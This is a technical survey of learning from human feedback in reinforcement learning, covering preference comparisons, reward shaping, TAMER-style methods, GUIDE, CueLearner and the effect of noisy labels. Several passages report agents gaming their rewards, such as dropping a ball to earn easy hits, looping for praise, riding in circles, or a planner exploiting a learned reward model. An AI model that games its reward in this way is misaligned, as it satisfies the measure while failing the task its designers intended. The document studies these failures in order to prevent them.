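| Game | Simulated trainer, compared with training on the game's score |
|---|---|
| BeamRider, Pong | Matched it or came close, with only 3,300 comparisons |
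| Seaquest, Q*bert | Came close in the end, but learned more slowly |
| Space Invaders, Breakout | Never matched it, but improved substantially |
| Enduro | Had difficulty, as training on the score did |

On most games, agents trained on human answers did as well as those trained on simulated answers or slightly worse, and often about as well as agents trained on 40% fewer simulated answers. Christiano and colleagues mention as likely causes mistakes, disagreement between contractors, and their uneven pace of work, which concentrated their answers on a few stages of training.

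The two exceptions were Q*bert and Enduro. In Q*bert, a game about hopping between coloured blocks, the human-trained agent never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of the game are confusing. In Enduro, a racing game that awards points for overtaking, the human-trained agent beat the one trained on the score. An agent that tries random actions seldom overtakes anyone, so the score gave it little to learn from, but people preferred any clip in which the car made progress towards overtaking.

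This help from human trainers depended on the learning algorithm. Christiano and colleagues used A3C, which explores Enduro badly, and they note that their human-trained agent only matched another algorithm, DQN. A year later, a group trained a DQN agent on simulated comparisons, and it scored 1,600 in Enduro, where A3C had scored 0. In BeamRider, A3C did better, scoring 10,000 to DQN's 3,000.

### A backflip that nobody could score

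The 2017 system also learned behaviour for which no reward function existed. Hopper, a one-legged robot, learned to backflip, land upright and repeat after 900 comparisons in less than an hour. Another robot learned to run on one leg after 800 comparisons, and an agent playing Enduro learned to keep its car level with other cars after about 1,300. The researchers gave this feedback themselves and judged the results by watching, so these examples show what the method can do but don't measure how reliably it works.

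Christiano and colleagues also tested whether agents learn better from comparisons or from total rewards. They replaced the simulated trainer's choices between clips with each clip's exact total reward, which should be more informative. On the robot tasks, comparisons worked much better, probably because the rewards varied so widely in size that the totals were hard to predict. On Atari, where the researchers reduced each reward to little more than its sign, neither kind of feedback was consistently better.

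Comparing single frames was much less useful than comparing clips. The agent learned more per comparison from longer clips, but less per frame, and people needed some time to understand even the shortest clip. The researchers chose the shortest clip length at which the time needed to judge a clip grew in proportion to its length.

Choosing carefully which pairs to show people does not always help the agent learn. Christiano and colleagues trained three reward models and showed people the pairs on which the models disagreed most, but on some tasks this worked worse than choosing pairs at random. Careful selection may still make the comparisons easier for people. In *CRED* (2026), 25 participants who compared robot routes found the pairs chosen by a more elaborate method easier to judge and less mentally demanding.

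### Starting from demonstrations

A comparison can't reward a good move that the agent never makes. To address this, the agent in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) first imitated recordings of an expert playing, then improved through comparisons. One version also generated comparisons automatically by pairing clips of the early agent with clips of the expert and marking the expert's as better.

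One study tested agents on nine games with 1,133 to 6,800 comparisons, mostly from a simulated trainer. At an assumed rate of 750 comparisons an hour, a person would need about nine hours to make 6,800. Agents trained on both demonstrations and comparisons outperformed agents trained only by imitation in every game except Private Eye, and in six of the nine games they did so with every amount of feedback tested.

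Demonstrations helped most where exploration was hard. Agents trained on comparisons alone made no progress in Montezuma's Revenge or Private Eye, two games with long stretches between rewards. In Q*bert, agents trained on demonstrations and about 1,100 comparisons did better than agents trained on 6,800 comparisons alone. Demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given score.

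The next table compares the version with free extra comparisons to an agent that had the same demonstrations and the game's real score:

| Game | Expert's average | Demonstrations and comparisons | Demonstrations and real score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beamrider | 16,204 | 4,100 | 5,170 |
| Breakout | 38 | 85 | 310 |
| Enduro | 641 | 1,200 | 1,930 |
| Hero | 71,023 | 35,000 | 106,000 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 33,220 | 3,000 | 4,640 |
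| Pong | −8 | 19 | 11 |
| Private Eye | 72,415 | 52,000 | 42,500 |
| Q*bert | 89,210 | 14,000 | 21,800 |
| Seaquest | 74,374 | 500 | 12,400 |

In two games, agents trained on comparisons did better than agents trained on the real score, although the score covered every step and the comparisons covered less than 1% of them. Hiding the end of an episode from the agent can hurt learning, as it did in Seaquest. The player's submarine has to surface for air, but the agent never learned to. Running out of air brought only a small penalty, and staying down left more time for shooting.

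Ibarz and colleagues also hired contractors with no experience of reinforcement learning. Agents trained by the contractors did better than those trained by the simulated trainer in Beamrider, worse in Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong, and about the same in the other five games. In Pong and Breakout, the contractors valued hitting the ball above scoring, so the agent could sometimes gain more reward by dropping a ball and getting an easy hit after the restart. In Montezuma's Revenge, they penalised deaths, which don't lower the game's score, and the agent became passive. The contractors were trying to encourage useful habits. Doing so had helped in Ant and Enduro, but it made the agents worse in these three games.

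### Fewer comparisons

*PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) cuts the number of comparisons with two changes. The first addresses the start of training, when an untrained robot only twitches and neither clip is worth choosing. Before the trainer compares any clips, the agent explores for 10,000 steps with a reward for reaching states unlike those it has already visited, so the first comparisons show a variety of movements.

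The second change lets the agent reuse old experience. Many efficient algorithms keep a replay buffer, as Deep TAMER does, but the stored rewards go out of date each time the reward model changes. PEBBLE recalculates all of them after every update. Ibarz and colleagues had already recalculated rewards whenever their agent drew old steps from its replay buffer. PEBBLE's larger advance was to combine reuse with early exploration and show how much each contributed. On a four-legged robot, recalculation improved performance a great deal, and exploration improved it further.

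With 1,400 simulated comparisons, PEBBLE matched an agent trained on the environment reward in three walking and running tasks. A version of the 2017 method with a newer learning algorithm, given up to 2,100 comparisons, did not match an agent trained with that same algorithm on the environment reward.

The researchers again did the human trials themselves, comparing one-second clips for at most an hour. Hopper learned a backflip from 50 comparisons, down from 900 in 2017. Neither team measured how well the robot flipped, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable, but the reduction is large. A two-legged robot trained on the built-in reward got the maximum score while walking on one leg, and it learned to use both from 200 human comparisons.

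### Comparing groups

Another way to save time is to get more from each answer. In *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a program sorts the agent's recent clips into clusters of similar behaviour and displays them as a circular chart. The trainer picks two groups, removes any clips that don't belong, and says which group is better. If one group has eight clips and the other five, the program turns the answer into eight pairs, out of a possible 40. Using every possible pair often left the agent stuck with a mediocre policy.

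Ten people with at least a year's experience of reinforcement learning taught Hopper to move forward, once with this interface and once with ordinary pairs. They gave feedback for 21 minutes each time, and the order varied between participants.

| | Ordinary pairs | Groups |
|---|---|---|
| Average environment reward of the trained agent | 648 | 1,043 |
| Answers that contradicted the environment reward | 12.8% | 10.8% |
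| Sessions with the better agent | 3 | 7 |

Participants produced 86.7% more pairwise preferences with groups, and the four best agents came from the group sessions. But Kompatscher and colleagues say the sample is too small to claim statistical significance. If the two interfaces were equally good, groups would win at least seven of ten sessions about 17% of the time by chance. Participants also found the group interface harder to use, and one called it more cognitively demanding.

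The article's headline figure, a 69% improvement, comes from simulated trainers that chose groups using the true rewards, which no person could do. With equal numbers of preferences, grouping's lead over ordinary pairs was no longer significant (p = 0.08), so much of the benefit may come from collecting more preferences per minute. On the simplest tasks, Mountain Car and a grid world, grouping improved results by only about 1%.

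### Other recent trials with people

Most recent studies with human trainers are small, and many train the agent offline, where it learns from a fixed set of recordings and never acts on its own. *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares human and simulated answers offline. When human answers replaced simulated ones, scores barely changed on Hopper, opening a door and opening a drawer, but they fell on two sets of recordings of a walking robot, from 108 to 91 and from 66 to 59. In *OPRIDE* (2026), 15 people with gaming experience compared recordings from five Atari games, and the method outperformed the methods it was compared with on all five.

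*LEMUR* (2026) trains one system on the answers of people who want different things. One trainer wanted a running robot to be fast and another wanted it to be calm. Each made 200 comparisons in under half an hour, and agents trained on their separate answers developed visibly different gaits. Both trainers were among the researchers, who describe the result as a feasibility test that gives little evidence of how non-experts would behave.

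Accurate answers don't guarantee a good reward model, either. In *Goodhart in the Planner* (2026), people's choices matched the true ranking on 97.6% of the pairs they decided, but a planning program still exploited the reward model.

### Do people add up rewards?

The Bradley–Terry formula above assumes that people choose the clip with the higher total reward. Knox and colleagues argue that people instead choose the clip in which the agent made better decisions.

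For example, an agent in a grid might get a reward of −1 per step and start each clip ten moves from the goal. In one clip it moves two squares closer, and in the other it moves two squares further away. Both clips have a total reward of −2, so the standard formula predicts that people will pick each one equally often, though almost anyone would pick the first.

Knox and colleagues replace the total with regret, which measures how far a clip falls short of the best possible behaviour. If V* is the return from a state when the agent acts perfectly, and chance plays no part in what happens, then

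regret = V*(start) − [total reward in the clip + V*(end)]

For the clip that approaches the goal, regret is −10 − (−2 − 8) = 0. For the other, it is −10 − (−2 − 12) = 4. Putting the negative of regret into the Bradley–Terry formula gives the first clip a 98% chance of being preferred. Regret is the sum of the advantages with the sign reversed, which resembles the idea behind COACH, except that regret compares each action with perfect play rather than with the agent's current behaviour.

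To test the two accounts, Knox and colleagues asked people on Mechanical Turk to compare clips of a delivery van in a grid of 100 squares. The van earned $50 for reaching its destination, lost $50 for hitting a sheep, and lost a small amount on most moves. Participants first learned these rules and drove the van themselves. After removing people who had misunderstood the task, the researchers had 1,812 answers from 50 people. The average loss was 0.62 under the summed-reward model, 0.57 under the regret model and 0.69 for guessing, which correspond to probabilities of roughly 54%, 57% and 50% for the answer the person actually gave. The regret model therefore described people better, but neither model predicted individual answers well.

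The choice of model mattered most when there were few answers. With between 18 and about 90 answers, the regret model led to a near-optimal policy more often than the summed-reward model. With 181 or more, both models always led to one. The summed-reward model reached this result only after the researchers collected a second batch of pairs chosen to suit it, because with the first batch alone it did worse than random driving.

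Regret is harder to use because the program must work out perfect behaviour for every reward function it considers. Knox and colleagues could approximate this in a small grid. Using regret also means assuming that trainers recognise perfect behaviour.

*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines the case where people judge clips by regret but the algorithm assumes they judge by summed reward. The reward model learns something close to the optimal advantage, which is 0 for the best action and negative for every other. An agent that maximises the sum of exact advantages still behaves optimally, since no policy can total more than 0. But comparisons don't determine the overall level of the predictions. If every prediction is 0.1 too high, the agent gets 0.1 each time it takes the best action, so in an episodic task it gains by never finishing. *PAWS*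 (2026) avoids treating an advantage as a reward by deliberately fitting an advantage function and using it to update the policy.

The question also affects simulated trainers, which usually choose the clip with the higher total reward, as the standard formula assumes. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) instead bases its simulated trainer's choices on regret, on the grounds that this is closer to how people answer.

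People comparing clips may not assume perfect play either. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car that can take a quick road along a cliff or a longer one inland. The cliff road is better for a perfect driver, but a trainer who chooses it may lead an imperfect agent to drive off the edge. In the paper's human study, changing what participants believed about an agent's abilities significantly changed their preferences. *SP3O* (2026) also drops the assumption of perfect play, and assumes only that trainers understand how the policy they are watching behaves and can guess what it will do next.

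Instructions can also change how people compare clips. Christiano and colleagues told their contractors to judge only events they saw in the clip, and Ibarz and colleagues did the same. This should lead people to compare clips by their summed reward, though contractors still rewarded progress towards overtaking in Enduro.

*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* tests whether people can be influenced to compare clips according to a chosen preference model. When the researchers displayed each clip's total reward or regret, or trained people to judge by one of them, participants followed the intended model closely. Changing only the wording of the question had a weaker effect, significant for some models and settings but not others. Displaying the figures requires knowing the reward function that the comparisons are supposed to reveal, so training is more practical. But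 when trained participants had to apply what they had learned to a new task, the training failed for one of the models, possibly because the extra work had tired them.

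## When does human feedback help an agent that already has a score to learn from?

In Mountain Car, the score doesn't distinguish a run that nearly reached the flag from one that never left the bottom of the valley. A person can see the difference and press "good" when the car swings higher. Knox and Stone (2010) argue in *Combining Manual Feedback with Subsequent MDP Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning* that the two signals complement each other. The environment reward can't be wrong because it defines the task, but it carries little information at most steps. Human feedback carries much more information per signal, though some of it is mistaken.

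Reward shaping gives an agent extra rewards for progress. Wiewiora (2017), in *Reward Shaping*, traces the technique to animal training. In *Phase-and-First-Arrival VLM Feedback for Sparse-Reward Reinforcement Learning in Surgical Manipulation* (2026), agents that learned five simulated surgical tasks from a rare reward alone succeeded 12.3% of the time on average, while agents that had exact information about which phase of the task they had reached succeeded 88.6% of the time. No human trainer would be that exact, so human feedback would probably help less.

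Extra rewards can also lead an agent away from the task. In 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded an agent for riding a bicycle towards a goal but didn't punish it for riding away. Klassen (2016) recounts in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* that the agent rode in circles around its starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres. This is a positive circuit, although the rewards came from a program rather than a person.

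### A bonus that leaves the best policy unchanged

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out what form a bonus must take to be safe. The designer gives each state s a number, Φ(s), called its potential, which should be higher for more promising states. When the agent moves from s to the next state, s′, it receives the environment reward plus

bonus = γ·Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

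Any policy that is best with this bonus is also best without it, and the reverse holds too.

For example, suppose A and B are neighbouring cells, B is closer to the goal, the agent loses 1 point per move, and the discount factor γ is 1. A trainer gives 3 points when the agent steps from A to B and none when it steps back. Alternatively, a designer sets the potentials Φ(A) = 0 and Φ(B) = 3.

| Move | Environment reward | With raw praise | With the potential-based bonus |
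|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | −1 | −1 + 3 = 2 | −1 + 3 = 2 |
| B to A | −1 | −1 | −1 − 3 = −4 |
| Whole loop | −2 | 1 | −2 |

When praise is added directly to the score, each loop forward and back earns a point, so an agent that paces for long enough can outscore one that goes to the goal. A potential-based bonus also rewards the step forward, but the agent loses it when it steps back, so the bonus doesn't change what the loop is worth.

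The γ in the formula makes the bonuses cancel for lower discount factors as well. The step forward then brings a bonus of 3γ. The step back brings −3 one step later, which the agent discounts to −3γ.

The same thing happens on longer routes. Each intermediate potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so after n steps the discounted bonuses add up to

γⁿ·Φ(last state) − Φ(first state)

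If the last state ends the task, the designer sets its potential to 0. If the task never ends and γ is below 1, γⁿ shrinks towards 0. In both cases the total is −Φ(first state) whatever route the agent takes, so the bonus changes every policy's return by the same amount.

The choice of potential still affects how fast the agent learns. Klassen's example is a grid where the agent loses 1 point per step and a move goes in the intended direction 80% of the time, and otherwise in a random one. A good potential is −d/0.8, where d is the distance to the goal, because this is roughly the best policy's expected return. An attempt to move towards the goal then earns an average bonus of about 1, which cancels the step penalty, while an attempt to move away loses about 2 points in total. The agent can tell a good move from a bad one without waiting to reach the goal.

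Ng and colleagues also showed that any other kind of bonus may change which policy is best, unless the designer knows more about the environment. Human feedback is another kind of bonus. To match the formula at γ = 1, a trainer's signals would have to add up to zero around every loop. In the dog-training study by Ho and colleagues, most people's signals did not add up to zero around the one six-move loop tested.

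In 2010, Knox and Stone tried converting the feedback into a potential after it was collected. They set each state's potential to the highest signal the trainer's reward model predicted for any action there. Of the eight methods they tested, this one had the least effect. They suspect that a trainer's signals mostly show which action is better in a given state and show little about which states are better. For example, if a trainer would give +1 for the right move in every square, every square has the same potential and the bonus is always zero. The trainers may also have adapted to TAMER, which does not use information about which states are better.

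The theorem doesn't guarantee faster learning, either. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* compares potential-based and ordinary shaping on a humanoid robot and reports only a marginal gain in learning speed from the potential-based version. That version was much less sensitive to the size of the bonus, which made it easier to tune.

### Adding feedback, biasing choices and sharing control

Knox and Stone's other methods drop the guarantee and use the trainer's model more directly. In their set-up, called TAMER+RL, a person first trains a TAMER agent. The finished reward model, Ĥ, then guides a Sarsa(λ) agent that learns from the environment reward. They tested eight methods on Mountain Car in 2010. Knox and Stone (2012), in *Reinforcement Learning from Simultaneous Human and MDP Reward*, took the four that had worked and tried them on CartPole too. In the table, β is the weight of the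 trainer's model:

| Method | How the agent uses Ĥ | Mountain Car | CartPole |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward shaping | Learns from the environment reward plus β·Ĥ(s, a) | Better than Sarsa(λ) alone | No significant effect |
| Q augmentation | Adds β·Ĥ(s, a) to Q(s, a), both to choose actions and to update Q | Better than Sarsa(λ) alone | Better than Sarsa(λ) and TAMER alone |
| Action biasing | Adds β·Ĥ(s, a) to Q(s, a) only to choose actions | Among the best two | Among the best two |
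| Control sharing | Takes TAMER's action with probability β, otherwise its own | Among the best two | Among the best two |

Action biasing and control sharing worked best. On both tasks, they beat Sarsa(λ) alone and TAMER alone in total reward and final performance. They were also less sensitive to the choice of β, which matters because a designer with a new task doesn't know the best value in advance. Adding feedback to the reward, the method other researchers suggested most often, worked worst.

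Knox and Stone's explanation is that shaping guides exploration indirectly, by altering the rewards the agent learns from, while action biasing guides it directly and leaves the rewards unchanged. Suppose the agent estimates a return of −100 for accelerating right and −102 for left, while the model of the trainer's feedback predicts −1 for right and +1 for left. Adding these predictions with a weight of β = 5 gives −105 for right and −97 for left, so the car goes left. In the 2010 experiments, β fell by 2% after each episode. If the estimates stay the same, β drops below 1 after 80 episodes and the agent goes back to accelerating right. A mistaken trainer can therefore delay the agent but can't permanently change its goal.

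The benefit of human feedback lasted beyond early training. In 2010, Knox and Stone let Sarsa(λ) practise on its own for 1,000 episodes, and it still trailed almost all of the combinations that had beaten it after 500. They used models from two of the 19 Mountain Car trainers, one of average quality and the best of the group. Several methods improved on both Sarsa(λ) and TAMER when they used the average trainer's model. With the best trainer's model, TAMER alone did so well that only action biasing and control sharing collected more reward over the whole run.

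The agent's starting values could undo much of this benefit. Sarsa(λ) alone did best when its estimates started too high, because it then tried every action and lowered the estimates. When a trainer's model pushed it towards good actions, it lowered the estimates for those actions first, so the bad actions it had not tried looked better. Nearly every combination worked better with low starting values.

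These experiments have limits. Knox and Stone compared the methods at the best weight they found for each, although they also examined other weights in the 2012 article. For CartPole, they had only one reward model, trained by one of the two researchers.

They also let a trainer give feedback while the agent was learning from the environment reward. The trainer's influence was strong in situations she had recently given feedback on and faded elsewhere. Agents using either action biasing or control sharing collected more reward than agents using Sarsa(λ) alone, even when the trainer started after 20 or 25 episodes. But one of the researchers did all the training, and three sessions per condition were too few for statistical significance.

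In the first study, Knox and Stone expected feedback to help most in tasks where an agent must explore a lot before it gets any reward that distinguishes good actions from bad, where it can get stuck on a mediocre solution, or where the reward is noisy. The later experiments mostly test the first of these predictions.

### FRESH in Bowling and Skiing

*FRESH* (Xiao, Clark and colleagues, 2020) uses two Atari games whose scores arrive late. In Bowling, the points for a strike come only after the next turn. In Skiing, the player learns only at the end of the run how many gates it passed.

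In FRESH, the trainer judges recorded games, which can be slowed down, so her reaction time matters much less than in TAMER. She marks actions and situations as good or bad, and can say she isn't sure or skip the rest of a recording. A neural network learns to predict her marks. It has ten output branches for actions and ten for situations, each trained on a different random part of the feedback, and the agent ignores a prediction when the branches' outputs differ too much. The agent gets an extra 0.2 points for taking the action predicted to be best and 0.1 for reaching a situation predicted to be good.

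The trainers gave only about one good mark for every five bad ones, probably because much of what they saw was random play. Knox and Stone found the opposite in live training, where trainers were generous. But FRESH turns the marks into bonuses that are never negative, so the agent can still collect them in a loop. Xiao and colleagues warn that this could happen early in training, before the network has seen enough varied feedback, so they added a penalty when the screen hardly changes between steps. The penalty discourages the agent from staying put, but it may not discourage it from travelling round a larger loop. They suggest potential-based bonuses as a better solution.

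FRESH averaged 187 points in Bowling, 21.4% more than a human expert. Double DQN, the best of the ordinary algorithms in the comparison, scored 70.5. In Skiing, FRESH matched the expert at about −4,400. The filtering mattered in Bowling, where an agent with one branch of each kind instead of ten scored below the expert on average.

There is little reason to think the agent needed both human feedback and the game score in Bowling, since Xiao and colleagues report that Deep TAMER scores around 180 there from feedback alone. The evidence for combining them is stronger in Skiing, where FRESH beat a policy that always took the action the feedback network rated best.

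Agents no longer need human feedback to play Bowling and Skiing well. Later in 2020, DeepMind's Agent57 passed the standard human scores on all 57 games of the usual Atari benchmark, including these two, without it. Agent57 needed nearly 80 billion frames of play, and a 2022 successor cut that by a factor of about 200. In such games, the benefit of feedback is now that it reduces how much an agent has to play. FRESH started from 500 human marks in Bowling and 5,000 in Skiing, and collected more as it trained.

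### GUIDE: ten minutes of ratings from fifty people

GUIDE, the 2024 method compared with Deep TAMER earlier, also adds feedback to the environment reward. The trainer moves a mouse over a window while the agent acts, and the pointer's position gives a rating at every step. She can express mild approval as easily as strong approval, and she doesn't have to decide when to press a key. Because the trainer rates every step, Zhang and colleagues shift the ratings back by a fixed delay instead of spreading each one over several earlier steps. They chose the delay, 2 seconds in Bowling and 1 second in the other tasks, after trying the system themselves.

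The agent's reward at each step is then

reward = trainer's rating + environment reward

and a standard algorithm, DDPG, maximises the return with γ = 0.99. Meanwhile a second network learns to predict the ratings from what the agent sees and does. After ten minutes the trainer stops, and this network supplies ratings in her place for another ten.

The 50 trainers were adults who knew nothing about the algorithms or the tasks. Zhang and colleagues told them only to assess how well the agent was doing. There were three tasks:

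- In Bowling, the agent makes one decision per roll, and its reward is the number of pins it knocks down.
- In Find Treasure, it explores a maze it can see only in part. It gets 10 points for reaching the treasure and loses 1 point per step, and an episode lasts at most 15 seconds.
- In Hide-and-Seek, it has to catch an opponent that moves through the maze and runs away when the agent comes near. The rewards are the same as in Find Treasure.

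In the two maze tasks, GUIDE's success rate was up to 30% higher than DDPG's without feedback, and it reached DDPG's level in half the training time. The 30% figure appears to apply to the 15 trainers who scored highest on a set of cognitive tests. Zhang and colleagues report a large improvement over DDPG across all 50 trainers but don't give a number. In Bowling, all the methods performed similarly, with GUIDE slightly ahead of DDPG.

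The difference fits Knox and Stone's prediction. In this version of Bowling, the number of pins knocked down measures how good the agent's one decision was, so a trainer who watches the pins fall can add very little. In the mazes, an agent that runs out of time gets the same penalty whether it searched well or kept returning to the same corner, but a trainer can rate the search itself. After two minutes of feedback, agents trained by the 15 high scorers were uncovering the maze in Find Treasure faster than agents without feedback. By the end of training, the two groups explored about equally fast, so on this measure feedback only gave the agents a head start.

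GUIDE uses the method that came last in the TAMER+RL experiments, but it didn't produce agents that wander around collecting praise. A likely reason is the scale of the ratings, which run from −1 to +1 in Zhang and colleagues' diagram of the method. In the mazes, even a trainer who gave the maximum rating at every step would only cancel the 1-point time penalty. No loop could earn a positive total, and the treasure would still be worth 10 points. A wider rating scale, or a task without a time penalty, would remove that protection.

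Newer systems also control the size of the signal they derive from human feedback. *Res-HIL* (2026), a method for training robot hands, penalises the steps just before a person has to intervene, with the largest penalty on the last one. It sets the penalty relative to the task's own reward and limits the total in episodes with many interventions, so that avoiding intervention never matters more than finishing the task.

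For the maze tasks, Zhang and colleagues also wrote a reward by hand. It rewarded the agent for exploring while the target was out of sight and for getting closer once it was visible. They treat this reward as an upper limit for GUIDE because a program computes it without delay or error. Agents with human trainers stayed below that limit, but came closer when the trainers had high test scores. Where a designer can write such a reward, it is probably the better choice, and it doesn't take up a trainer's time. Zhang and colleagues are right that writing one often takes expert knowledge and much trial and error, but their own tasks don't demonstrate this. The case for GUIDE is stronger in tasks where people can recognise progress but can't define it.

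The GUIDE study leaves two parts of its method largely untested. GUIDE differs from the Deep TAMER baseline in both its interface and its use of the environment reward, so the results don't show how much the mouse ratings contributed compared with key presses. Zhang and colleagues evaluate the network that replaces the trainer mostly by displaying its ratings for new episodes, which look sensible.

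### Feedback that gives a direction

An agent can learn from a rating that an action was poor, but not how to correct it. *CueLearner* (Schiavi, Cramariuc and colleagues, 2025) uses relative feedback, where the trainer says how the last action should change, for example "more to the left". The trainer doesn't need to know the exact right action, which a demonstration would require.

A network learns from these labels to predict the correction for any state and action. When the agent proposes a direction, the program applies the predicted correction, gets another from the network, and repeats this until the changes become small. The program corrects the agent in every second episode and stops doing so after a set number of episodes. Throughout, the agent learns from the environment reward, which the feedback does not change. This is close to control sharing, which Knox and Stone had found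 more reliable than reward shaping.

Schiavi and colleagues tested the method on two simulated tasks with rare rewards. In billiards, the agent chooses a direction for the cue ball and gets 1 point if it pockets a ball. In navigation, a four-legged robot gets 10 points for reaching a goal 5 to 15 metres away and loses 10 for a collision.

| | Billiards | Navigation |
|---|---|---|
| No guidance | Learned, but slowly | Ineffective |
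| Relative feedback | 500 to 1,000 labels cut training steps by about a third | 350 to 500 labels were enough |
| Good/bad labels | Five times as many for the same gain | Almost ten times as many |
| Demonstrations | About as many as relative feedback | 50 to 100 |

The comparison with good/bad labels probably exaggerates the advantage of relative feedback over a live trainer with two buttons. Programs supplied all the labels in the table, and they called an action "good" only if it was within 5 degrees of the correct direction in billiards, or 20 degrees in navigation. Schiavi and colleagues collected relative feedback on random actions. If the good/bad labels also described random actions, only about one in 36 would have been "good" in billiards and one in nine in navigation. An agent learns very little from being told "bad" 35 times out of 36, but it can use "further left" every time.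 Someone training a TAMER agent gives feedback as it improves, so she soon has more good actions to approve.

As with GUIDE, a simple rule was competitive in one of the tasks, navigation, where guiding the robot straight towards the goal worked about as well as demonstrations. In billiards, relative feedback did better than the rule of hitting the closest ball.

The only clear test with human labels was a practical one. The researchers themselves gave 500 labels in under 40 minutes, less than five seconds each, by choosing whether the robot's direction was correct or should turn clockwise or anticlockwise. They used this feedback to train a policy in simulation, then put it on a real robot, which got through several obstacle courses with only minor scrapes. They had no comparison group, so the test shows that the labelling is feasible but not how much it helped.

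The same kind of feedback can adjust a policy after training. When Schiavi and colleagues rotated the robot's distance sensor by 15 degrees, its success rate fell from 93% to 72%, and 500 labels brought it back to 82%. About 500 labels also taught the robot to pass obstacles on a chosen side, raising how often it did so from 48% to 96%. Feedback didn't help in a building with doorways and narrow corridors, which was unlike anything in the robot's training. Success fell from 68% to 65% when corrections were limited to 60 degrees, and to 61% when the limit was 180 degrees. With the larger limit, a planning program that supplied the corrections directly raised success to 93%, so better corrections existed, but the network hadn't learned them from the labels.

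## How sensitive is training to errors, drift and differences between people?

Human trainers press the wrong key, respond late, change their standards and disagree with one another. More feedback makes up for some of these problems, but no amount corrects those that bias the agent in the same direction every time.

### Errors that average out

Suppose a trainer compares two clips and prefers clip A with probability p, but hits the wrong key with probability ε. The program records A if she meant A and hit the right key, or if she meant B and hit the wrong one. The probability of that is

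p·(1 − ε) + (1 − p)·ε = (1 − 2ε)·p + ε

With ε = 0.1, a p of 0.8 becomes 0.74, and a p of 0.5 does not change. As long as ε is below 0.5, a stronger preference still gives a higher number, so the order of the clips stays the same. At ε = 0.5 the answers are random, and above that the order reverses.

The errors do cost data. A preference shows in how far the share of A answers lies from one half, and the errors shrink that distance by a factor of 1 − 2ε. Chance fluctuations shrink only with the square root of the number of answers, so the trainer has to give roughly 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many:

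| Wrong answers (ε) | Answers needed, compared with no errors |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.6 times |
| 20% | 2.8 times |
| 30% | 6.3 times |
| 40% | 25 times |

These figures apply to closely matched pairs. Errors have a larger effect when one option is obviously better. A trainer who never errs can settle such a pair with one answer, but if she errs 10% of the time, it takes five answers for the majority to be right 99% of the time.

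Random errors also distort the size of reward differences. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a reward difference of 1 between two clips means that people prefer the better one 73% of the time, and a difference of 4.6 means 99%. If 10% of preferences are recorded the wrong way round, those shares fall to 68% and 89%. A reward model that doesn't allow for errors will then estimate the differences as 0.8 and 2.1, shrinking the large one far more than the small one. That could matter for an agent that has to weigh a rare disaster against small everyday gains.

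The calculation assumes that errors are equally likely in all pairs. If a trainer doesn't notice that a fast robot is about to fall, and picks the fast clip in 70% of such pairs, collecting more answers only makes the wrong result more certain. Adding trainers doesn't help either if they share the same mistake, as in the 2018 Atari experiments, where the contractors who taught Pong valued hitting the ball above scoring.

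### Five imperfect trainers

In *B-Pref*, Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021) built five simulated trainers with one fault each to find out which faults matter. Each is a modified version of a perfect trainer, which always picks the clip with the higher total environment reward. They tested the trainers with PEBBLE and an updated version of the 2017 preference-learning system, in two walking tasks and two robot-arm tasks.

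| Fault | What the program does | Effect on the agents |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | Picks the better clip only with the Bradley–Terry probability | Often poor performance |
| Mistakes | Flips 10% of its answers | Often poor performance |
| Short-sightedness | Gives each step 10% less weight than the step after it | Not singled out as good or bad |
| Skipped queries | Gives no answer if neither clip earns enough reward | Little harm; better than perfect answers on a hard task |
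| Ties | Calls two clips equal if their rewards are close | Little harm; better than perfect answers on a hard task |

Lee and colleagues, whose hard task was walking on four legs, show the size of these effects only in charts. But the charts show clearly enough that wrong answers hurt training, while withholding an answer does little harm and can even help. It likely helps because a perfect trainer declares a winner even when two clips earn 25.0 and 25.1, and the reward model is then trained to separate clips that are practically the same. The program that calls ties does so when the difference in reward is less than a tenth of the agent's current average per clip. An answer of "about the same" is therefore informative, and an interface that forces the trainer to choose loses that information.

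Training suffered with the random-choice trainer even though it answers exactly as the reward model assumes people do. Its errors average out, but it makes a great many. It picks the worse of two clips 27% of the time when they differ by 1 point, and 45% of the time when they differ by 0.2. Modeling the trainer correctly doesn't help much when its answers contain so little information.

Short-sightedness is the only one of the five faults that produces the same errors each time. In a clip of 50 steps, the last ten get about two thirds of the weight in the trainer's score. Suppose one clip earns 1 point on each of its first 40 steps and nothing afterwards, while another earns points only on its last ten steps, 1 on each. Their totals are 40 and 10, but the short-sighted trainer scores them 3.4 and 6.5 and picks the worse clip every time. This fault is harmless when behaviour is much the same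 throughout a clip, as in steady walking. It would do more harm in a task where an agent can start well and finish badly, or the reverse.

### One wrong answer in ten

Cheng, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RIME*, put numbers on the damage from flipped answers. These are PEBBLE's returns on the two walking tasks, where the maximum is 1,000:

| Wrong answers | Two-legged walker | Four-legged walker |
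|---|---|---|
| 10% | 749 | 292 |
| 20% | 490 | 171 |
| 30% | 230 | 125 |

Doubling the number of comparisons helped little. This is expected at the higher error rates, where the calculated requirement is about three and six times as many. But Cheng and colleagues also describe ways in which wrong answers do more than dilute the right ones.

A neural network tends to learn general patterns first and then memorise the individual errors in its data. With only a few hundred or thousand comparisons, it can memorise many of them. Early errors are also a problem for PEBBLE, whose agent switches after its initial exploration to a reward model fitted to the first few comparisons. If those contain errors, the agent's value estimates come out wrong and it loses much of what it learned while exploring. Cheng and colleagues saw this loss in both walking tasks when 30% of the answers were wrong.

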